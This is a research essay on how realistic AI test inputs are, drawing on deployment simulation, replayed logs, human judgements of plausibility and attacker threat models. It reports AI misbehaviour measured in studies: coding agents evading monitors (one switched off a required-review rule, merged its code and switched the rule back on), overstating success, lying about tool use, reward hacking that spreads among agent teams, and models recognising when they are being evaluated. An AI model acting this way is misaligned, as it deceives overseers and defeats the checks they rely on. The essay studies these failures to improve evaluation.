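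Still, there is good reason to expect difficult prompts to mislead, because a new model can get worse on them while getting better on everything else. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent crime on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real traffic, the rate of such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had predicted a fall from 26 to 14.

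The forecasts of actual rates were decent on the whole. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues had also registered a harder test, which compared the simulation with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation failed that test because, although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

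Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show why. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. For fabricated facts, the forecast was much worse than assuming no change. These two results nearly cancel out in the scoring rule, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, while the previous model's rate would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

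Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption in eight, compared with three of the other nine. This is less useful than it sounds, because a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, and selecting the ones that did necessarily puts a rule that always predicts no change at a disadvantage. The evidence is fairly good that the simulation detects the direction of large shifts, but weak that its forecasts are more accurate overall than last month's rates.

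A no-change rule also can't reveal new behaviours. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that running their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have surfaced it before release. This is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many other kinds the search would catch. A failure that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages would probably not show up in samples of this size.

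### Where the errors came from

A bad forecast could mean that the old prefixes no longer resemble what users send. It could also mean that the replay differs from the real product in some other way. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, then

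forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual]

The first bracket changes only the prefixes, so it measures the error from using old ones. The second uses the right prefixes, so the remaining error comes from the replay environment. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if the old prefixes double the forecast and the environment cuts it to a quarter, the forecast will be half what it should be.

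The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the product's, which they have since fixed. These results suggest that users' messages changed little enough between these releases for old logs to stand in for new messages.

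Recreating the environment is hardest for agents. A coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, in a study based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With all four aids, the realism win rate (here, how often a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in a pair) rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

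Replayed conversations also look more like real use than handwritten tests do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real traffic or tests. It labelled as tests 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

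### Traffic changes from week to week

Williams and colleagues found that the median category's rate varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model's deployment and the next. Switching models mattered more only in the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) during these periods, so users didn't cause all of the variation.

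The failure rate of GPT-5.2 is an average over particular weeks of traffic, so a forecast based on other weeks could be off by more than the new model changes the rate. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, which protects against seasonal quirks, but they concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

Coding has changed faster. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. A test built from the February sessions would have underweighted what became the most common way of working.

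### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay the public WildChat dataset, whose million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 of them and compared the results with real traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were correct 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

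Two of the same researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), report somewhat different figures in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They attribute the differences to using five models instead of three, having added OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5 Thinking. Across the misalignment categories, the average error with five models was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 with three models. Both sets of figures suggest that outsiders, who normally can't see the reasoning, lose some but not most of their accuracy without it. The loss was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

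Sheahan and Carroll also found that 95% of the predictions, across 19 categories, were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. If WildChat predicts 10 failures per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. That is good enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but two models would have to differ greatly before a tester could rank them on a single category with any confidence. (Over all kinds of misbehaviour together, WildChat ranked models much as Petri did, a tool that invents its own test scenarios.)

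WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two averages treat extreme errors differently. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size. It is also expected, since about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. All the comparisons were with real ChatGPT traffic, so the results don't show how good a guide WildChat would be to a dedicated coding agent, where the mismatch is presumably worse.

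### Logs are a selection

A sample of what users sent always covers only some users, on channels that someone recorded. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and conversations from staff accounts, ChatGPT Enterprise (the business version), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API (the interface that other companies' software uses). They also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

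Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and all of them are understandable. But they may well be related to the failures of interest. People might choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, for example. Suppose the excluded traffic is 30% of all messages and fails five times as often as the rest. If the included traffic fails at rate r, the overall rate is

0.7 · r + 0.3 · 5r = 2.2r

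and a perfect forecast for the included traffic would be less than half of the overall rate. The comparison after release wouldn't reveal this, because the same exclusions apply on both sides. The same goes for the grader: if it overlooks a certain kind of lie, it does so before and after release, and the forecast matches. Checking a forecast against what happened is a real test, but only of the slice that the developer recorded and of the behaviour that its grader can see.

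Public logs have selection problems of their own. Developers appear in SWE-chat only if they installed a particular logging tool, worked on a public project and opted in, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. The tool saves a session only when the developer commits code, so sessions where the agent did so badly that the developer gave up may be missing. The average success rating for recorded sessions is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if 30% were.

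Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much the choice of log can matter. It applied the same graders to a total of 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own staff. One behaviour it studied was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review or monitoring process without permission. In one case, the agent switched off the rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its code and then switched the rule back on. Transluce counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

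| | SWE-chat | Transluce staff |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overstating success, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A rate that rounds to 0.0% of the 3,671 staff sessions means at most one severe case, which would put the 95% upper limit at about 0.13%. Both sets of sessions are real, but they come from different users with different projects and habits.

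The SWE-chat figure also depends heavily on one person. A single user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half of the total, and without those cases the rate would drop from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can't evade a review that nobody asked for, so the rate is really a product:

P(evasion) = P(the session has a review rule) × P(evasion, given such a rule)

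The first factor describes the users, and the second mostly describes the agent. A company that requires review of every change should care mostly about the second, and the 1.9% figure would probably understate its risk. Reporting the two factors separately would make the result much easier to apply to another workplace.

### New models bring new uses

An obvious objection is that people do new things with a more capable model, and old logs contain none of them. The effect could be large. If 2% of the messages to a new model were of a new kind, and 1% of the replies to them were bad, those messages alone would add 20 failures per 100,000. That is more than the total rate Williams and colleagues observed for GPT-5.4 in half of their 20 categories.

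Defenders of logs can point out that the measured effect of old prefixes was a factor of about 2.5 at worst. People's habits changed less between releases than the objection assumes. A developer can also release a model to a small group first, collect their conversations and rerun the forecast with the new uses included.

The reply holds for the kind of release that Williams and colleagues studied, where one chat model replaced another after a few months. They warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden jumps in what a model can do. They also left the API and Codex out of their measurement, and new uses seem likely to show up early there. A new kind of product has no predecessor whose logs can be replayed, so the developer has to use some other idea of realism until users arrive.

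### Agents that learn from other agents

Another objection is that most of the logged conversations above involve one user and one model, while companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and allowed the agent to stop and report the fault.

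Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

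A tester who had only logs of agents working alone would badly underestimate cheating in a team like this. Logs of agent teams could avoid this problem. The shared record is part of each agent's input, so they would include the teammates' cheats.

That reply is right as far as it goes, but replaying such logs one response at a time has a further problem. If a share c of agents have an accepted cheat in view, Vaid's figures imply a cheating rate of about

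0.94 · c + 0.04 · (1 − c)

This is 5% when c is 1% and 49% when c is 50%. A replay takes c from the old logs, where the old model wrote the shared record. But in use, c depends on how often the new model's own agents cheat. A model that is slightly more willing to cheat first will add more cheats to the record, which lead to further cheating. To capture this, a developer would have to replay the whole team from the start and let the record build up again. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models at least let agents see the graded work of other agents.

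Small details of the environment also matter. In one comparison, adding one sentence to the instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though their record was empty. A replay of the same task without that sentence would have produced a very different forecast.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most experiments also used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*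 describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board that agents shared. But the agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so it is unclear how much the others' messages changed what they did.

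## Realistic as judged plausible by people

Likelihoods and logs depend on text people have already written, but a human reader can recognise a sensible input that has never occurred. Suppose a hospital launches an assistant three days after a regulator approves a new drug. No log contains a nurse's question about the drug, and an older language model would assign its name a very low probability. Any nurse would still recognise the question as one the assistant will soon receive.

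People also decide what a system ought to handle, which past inputs can't show. If people who dictate their messages gave up on a chatbot because it kept misunderstanding them, its recent logs would contain few dictated messages, and a test built from those logs would mostly miss the problem. A panel of readers could add dictated messages to the test because the chatbot should handle them, however few it now receives.

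### Natural, faithful or foreseeable

To find out whether people consider an input realistic, researchers have asked them at least three different questions. The first is whether the input looks natural. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) asked judges whether a text was coherent, well-formed and likely to come from a human. The second is whether an altered input keeps its original meaning, which matters because a change in the system's answer is an error only if the right answer stayed the same. The third is whether someone could be expected to send the input.

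Whether an altered text reads naturally and whether it keeps its meaning are separate questions, and the answers often differ. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, which reads well but alters the meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, point out that a fluency filter might discard a film review as unnatural because it has "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take", although the review keeps its meaning and imitates well what users type.

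Naturalness also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence could raise no suspicion in a young child's homework but look very odd in an academic paper. Judges therefore need to know where the input is supposed to appear, or they will imagine different settings.

### Annotator agreement and image scores

The clearest evidence that human selection changes results comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. Following the original procedure closely, they gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, showed each to at least ten paid workers, and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in the label. They then chose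 ten photographs per label in three different ways and removed any mislabelled ones by hand.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

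All three tests contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but average accuracy differs by 14 points. This is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, from 2012, and networks tuned to match it. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed between the original test and the matched one. The choice of photographs therefore mattered much more for measuring a classifier's accuracy than for judging which classifier was better.

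The drop in the first row is puzzling because the matched photographs were supposed to be as easy to recognise as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of it to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would accept a label, and the error doesn't cancel out when a researcher uses the estimate to choose photographs.

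A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are only clear photographs, which 90% of people would accept, and doubtful ones, which 50% would accept. The Flickr candidates are 20% clear and 80% doubtful. ImageNet has already been through a filter, so it is 80% clear and 20% doubtful. Now take a photograph that eight of ten workers accepted. The chance of this result is 19.4% for a clear photograph and 4.4% for a doubtful one. By Bayes' rule,

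P(clear | 8 of 10, Flickr) = (0.2 × 0.194) / (0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.044) ≈ 52%

P(clear | 8 of 10, ImageNet) = (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) ≈ 95%

The two photographs have the same score, but on average 71% of people would accept the one from Flickr and 88% would accept the one from ImageNet. Matching the scores therefore fills the new test with harder photographs that scored too high because the workers who judged them happened to be generous.

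Checking the match with the same scores used to make it can't reveal this. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin will look like a perfect match, and only more flips can show that it is fair.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again by showing each photograph to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured averages of 71% for the original test and 73% for the matched one. The new averages were 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for the matched test, so the matched photographs were harder. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained,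 give or take 1.5. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies, and a different correction left 4.6 points. But there is also evidence for the main finding outside the model. When they repeated the matching with five workers' answers per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if the bias contributes to the gap.

More workers reduce the bias but never remove it entirely. In a simple version of the problem that Engstrom and colleagues solve exactly, a share k/(n + k) of the new test still looks like the unfiltered candidates when n workers rate them, where k is larger the more alike the candidates are. If k is 4, that share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. The same bias should appear whenever a tester keeps the prompts that a few raters scored as realistic. Some of those prompts will have scored well by chance, and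 the tester needs a second set of raters to find out how many.

### What readers made of altered text

Researchers also test text classifiers with programs that alter a passage, usually by swapping words for near-synonyms, until the classifier changes its answer. Morris and colleagues tested two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose creators had reported that the changes kept the meaning. Human raters scored how much they agreed with that claim on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

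Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules to fit human judgement and added a grammar check, which cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. By contrast, under the perplexity limit of Boreiko and colleagues, the strongest jailbreak still succeeded 82% of the time once its search took the limit into account. TextFooler's search also took its new rules into account at every step. The results probably differ because a jailbreak can use any words, while a synonym attack has to preserve an existing sentence.

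The rules also affected which program looked better. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but under laxer rules. When both programs used the same rules, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks. The texts were short reviews, mostly of films. Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews in random order, said whether each was positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. They gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals.

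Four of the attacks show how far naturalness and meaning can come apart:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Readers found BAE's altered reviews less suspicious than Kuleshov's, but they gave BAE's reviews the original label only slightly more often than chance. When BAE turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier is right to change its answer. A tester who kept the more natural texts would therefore prefer BAE to Kuleshov and count many correct answers as failures.

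Readers suspected only 44.6% of the altered reviews in which they saw grammatical errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they associate mistakes with people. Unclear meaning predicted suspicion much better. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for people's judgements. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on AI peer review, reports similarity scores above 0.98 out of 1 for sentences altered by TextFooler and another attack, BERT-Attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the same two attacks 2.47 and 2.07 out of 4 for preserving meaning. The texts were different, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

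Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that these attacks would fail wherever people check the text. But the participants knew that some reviews had been altered, and half of the reviews were. If only one review in a thousand were altered and readers were equally suspicious, 0.3% of the reviews they flagged would be altered. The conclusion also applies only where a person reads the input, and Dyrmishi and colleagues make an exception for systems that don't involve people. Fake news has to convince readers, but nobody reads most of what people send to a chatbot, so an attacker's messages there don't need to sound natural.

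Requiring naturalness usually makes a classifier look more robust. In the study by Gabriel and colleagues, judges rated 53% of TextFooler's hate-speech examples as natural, and these examples fooled the target classifier 69% of the time. For the most natural method, judges rated 73% of examples as natural, and the classifier was fooled 21% of the time. The relationship isn't strict, since judges rated only 27% of a third method's examples as natural, and these fooled the classifier 30% of the time.

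Newer attacks get better ratings from far fewer people. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), three annotators judged attacks on systems that look up documents before they answer. They rated the new method's reasoning as natural in 90% of judgements on factual questions and 97% on opinion questions. But they saw only 17 factual cases and 49 opinion cases, all ones where two cruder attacks had also succeeded. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four human raters. Other researchers use a language model as the rater, as *LBA* (2026) does for fluency. None of these studies had close to 378 human participants, so it is still unclear whether the newer attacks would pass a test of that size.

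### Telling real conversations from artificial ones

Recent studies ask people to judge whole conversations. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who reveal what they want bit by bit, make mistakes and correct the assistant. Annotators read real and simulated sessions of similar length and formatting, and judged whether each user was a person. They labeled 75% of the real users and 72% of the simulated ones as human. Their overall accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

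The sample was small: the percentages appear to come from 33 correct judgements out of 64, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 63%. The annotators also agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, so their judgements would make a poor filter. They mistook a quarter of the real users for machines, and a tester who relied on them would discard those users' sessions as unrealistic.

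People did better than AI models at spotting tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Their simple human baseline scored 0.92, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83.

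That gap may have closed. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, which scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). But it used different transcripts, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than before, and it had no human baseline. The human score is a bigger problem for test designers than the models' scores. If people can easily tell most tests from real use, those tests fail even the plausibility standard, which the designers could have checked by showing the tests to a few colleagues.

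### Hand-picked questions and overconfidence

Psychologists faced the problem of choosing test items long before AI researchers did. In the 1940s and 1950s, Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. To study how people judge size, he arranged for a student to be stopped at intervals during her daily life and asked about the size of whatever she was looking at. Other experimenters would have arranged objects in a laboratory.

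The idea had its best-known success in research on overconfidence. In many experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the choice of questions caused this. They asked German participants which of two German cities had more inhabitants, and drew the cities at random from all those with more than 100,000 people. On a conventional set of hand-picked questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points. On the sampled questions, the difference almost disappeared. Juslin (1994) found a similar result with questions about countries.

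Their explanation is that people rely on cues. Suppose someone guesses that a city with a top football team is the larger of two. This rule works for 80% of pairs, so they are 80% confident. A question-setter who likes surprising answers will favour pairs where the rule fails. If it works for only 60% of the chosen pairs, the person will appear overconfident by 20 points, even though their confidence was right for cities in general. Similarly, a tester who collects plausible but tricky prompts may get a badly misleading failure rate for a language model, even if each prompt is realistic on its own.

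Later work disputed how much of the effect selection explains. Griffin and Tversky (1992) sampled pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence on hard questions, such as which state had the higher voter turnout. Hand-picked questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty might be the real cause. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) replied with a review of 130 data sets. Overconfidence was close to zero for sampled questions but remained for selected ones, and they argued that difficulty did not account for the difference. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) found that overconfidence also depended on the question format. With sampled questions, it was small when people chose between two answers. When people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges contained it. Selection probably explains much of the original finding for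 two-choice questions, but it does not explain all overconfidence.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act also requires a judgement of plausibility. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, an employer might well use a tool sold for ranking job applicants to decide whom to dismiss. The mention of other AI systems matters for teams of agents, where an input may come from another agent.

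Several duties for high-risk systems rely on the definition. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that may arise from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires instructions that warn of foreseeable circumstances in which either could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires human oversight aimed at preventing or reducing those risks. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

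The Act gives no frequency above which a misuse becomes foreseeable, so two careful providers could choose different cutoffs. It also ties testing thresholds to the system's intended purpose, which means a provider might list a misuse in its risk assessment and never measure how often the system fails under it. But Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after release. If an unpredicted misuse then appears in the logs, the provider can't easily call it unforeseeable.

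### Inputs that nobody imagined or believed

People are much better at recognising a plausible input than at thinking of one. Anybody would accept that a user might ask in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology, but few test authors would have thought of it. Rahn and colleagues used this kind of query to get Llama 3.1 8B to predict that AI would rule humanity. People hired to attack a system will think of some inputs that test authors miss, but they have the same difficulty.

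People also tend not to notice what is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full diagram, participants assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several major causes, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. The share for "other" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A panel that reviews a list of test prompts is likely to overestimate its completeness in the same way. Automated search can help by proposing inputs that nobody thought of, so that people only have to recognise which ones are realistic.

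Searching for harmful inputs doesn't help if reviewers then reject them as far-fetched. Reviewers' experience is a poor guide to what a large service will receive. Someone who read 100 messages a day for 40 years would see about 1.5 million. If one message in ten million were of some dangerous kind, that reader would have an 86% chance of never seeing one, and could sincerely believe that nobody writes such messages. A service with a billion messages a day would receive about a hundred daily. Reviewers should therefore record whether they reject an input because it couldn't occur or only because it seems rare, and testers should keep the rare ones if a failure would be serious.

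## Realistic as within reach of a specified attacker

Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison, and posts it online. The prompt had never appeared in the logs before, but the next day thousands of people might send it. They send it because it works, and most of them will stop if the developer fixes the failure. The frequency of an attack therefore depends on whether the system fails, and past traffic is almost useless for predicting new attacks. This is why security researchers ask what an attacker could send rather than what people usually send.

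### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model replaces the reference distribution with a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal determines what counts as success. A thief with a stolen phone needs its face recognition to make one specific error, while a spammer can use any error that lets a message through. The attacker's knowledge of the system can range from nothing to every parameter. Access covers what the attacker can do with the system, such as how many times they can try and whether they see only its final answers. The budget includes money, time, computing power and skill.

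Together, these determine the set S of inputs the attacker could produce and how hard it is to find one that works. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five such sets and look for a real situation that fits each.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found none |
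| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that wouldn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that has to fool a camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

An attacker with more knowledge or access can always imitate one with less. A complete test should therefore never find a system safer against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence that the test missed something.

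Who moves first also matters. If attackers commit to a method before the developer builds the system, their inputs form a distribution that the developer can sample and train on. If the developer moves first, attackers can study the finished system and adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often fail against adaptive attackers.

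### Failure rates and attack costs

"The system fails on 1% of attacks" describes a single draw from some collection of attacks. A threat model supports a different kind of claim: "an attacker who spends B succeeds with probability q". If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the budget buys B/c attempts, and the formula for at least one failure in n uses gives

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

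Suppose two chatbots each fail on 1% of an attacker's attempts. The first charges one cent per attempt. The second blocks the attacker's account after each unsuccessful attempt, and a new account costs one euro. An attacker with ten euros gets 1,000 attempts at the first chatbot and has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. The same attacker gets ten attempts at the second and has a 9.6% chance. Both chatbots have the same failure rate, so we can't tell from that rate which one is harder to attack.

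An attacker who learns from failed attempts will succeed more often than this formula predicts. Testers can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by giving people or programs a budget and recording how often they succeed.

### Small changes to images

Researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a photograph, and many presented this as a security problem. For years, the standard attacker in this research received a random photograph and could change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues identified well over fifty papers that used essentially these rules, and asked who would attack a real system this way.

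The usual example was someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker who wants a crash could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle missing signs anyway. In other examples, an attacker might benefit from a subtle change but could use an obvious one if the subtle one failed.

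A defence against small changes may do little against larger ones. The leading defence for images of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed bigger changes that left the digit obvious to a person, the defence failed every time. Many defences also increased the error rate on unaltered images, which helps any attacker who submits ordinary images until one is misread.

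Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument and added his own view to the paper. He argued that researchers should approximate the conditions a system will meet in use, including how often an attacker is present. Suppose a defence adds e percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes a points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if the share of attacked inputs is greater than

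e / (e + a)

In a comparison that Goodfellow cites, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A defence with e = 4 and a = 52 would have that threshold. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, we replace a with 100a, and the threshold falls to 0.08%. Crafted attacks made up 0.001% of the million requests in the invented log, so the same defence would be worthwhile there only if each successful attack did about 7,700 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

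This calculation is a sensible way to weigh attacks against ordinary use, but the share of attacks is unstable. If a developer removes the defence because attacks are rare, attacks may become common.

Later work on text often drops the restriction to small changes. Someone attacking a chatbot can usually type anything, so the last row of the table above is the natural starting point.

### What attackers do in practice

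Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incidents that involved gradients or the kind of inputs that academic attacks produce.

They then examined a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small share of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

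This is good evidence that simple methods often work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page an attacker had optimised well enough to make the detector confident that it was safe. An incident database also depends on someone noticing an attack and working out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They end their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer that they cannot prove it yet.

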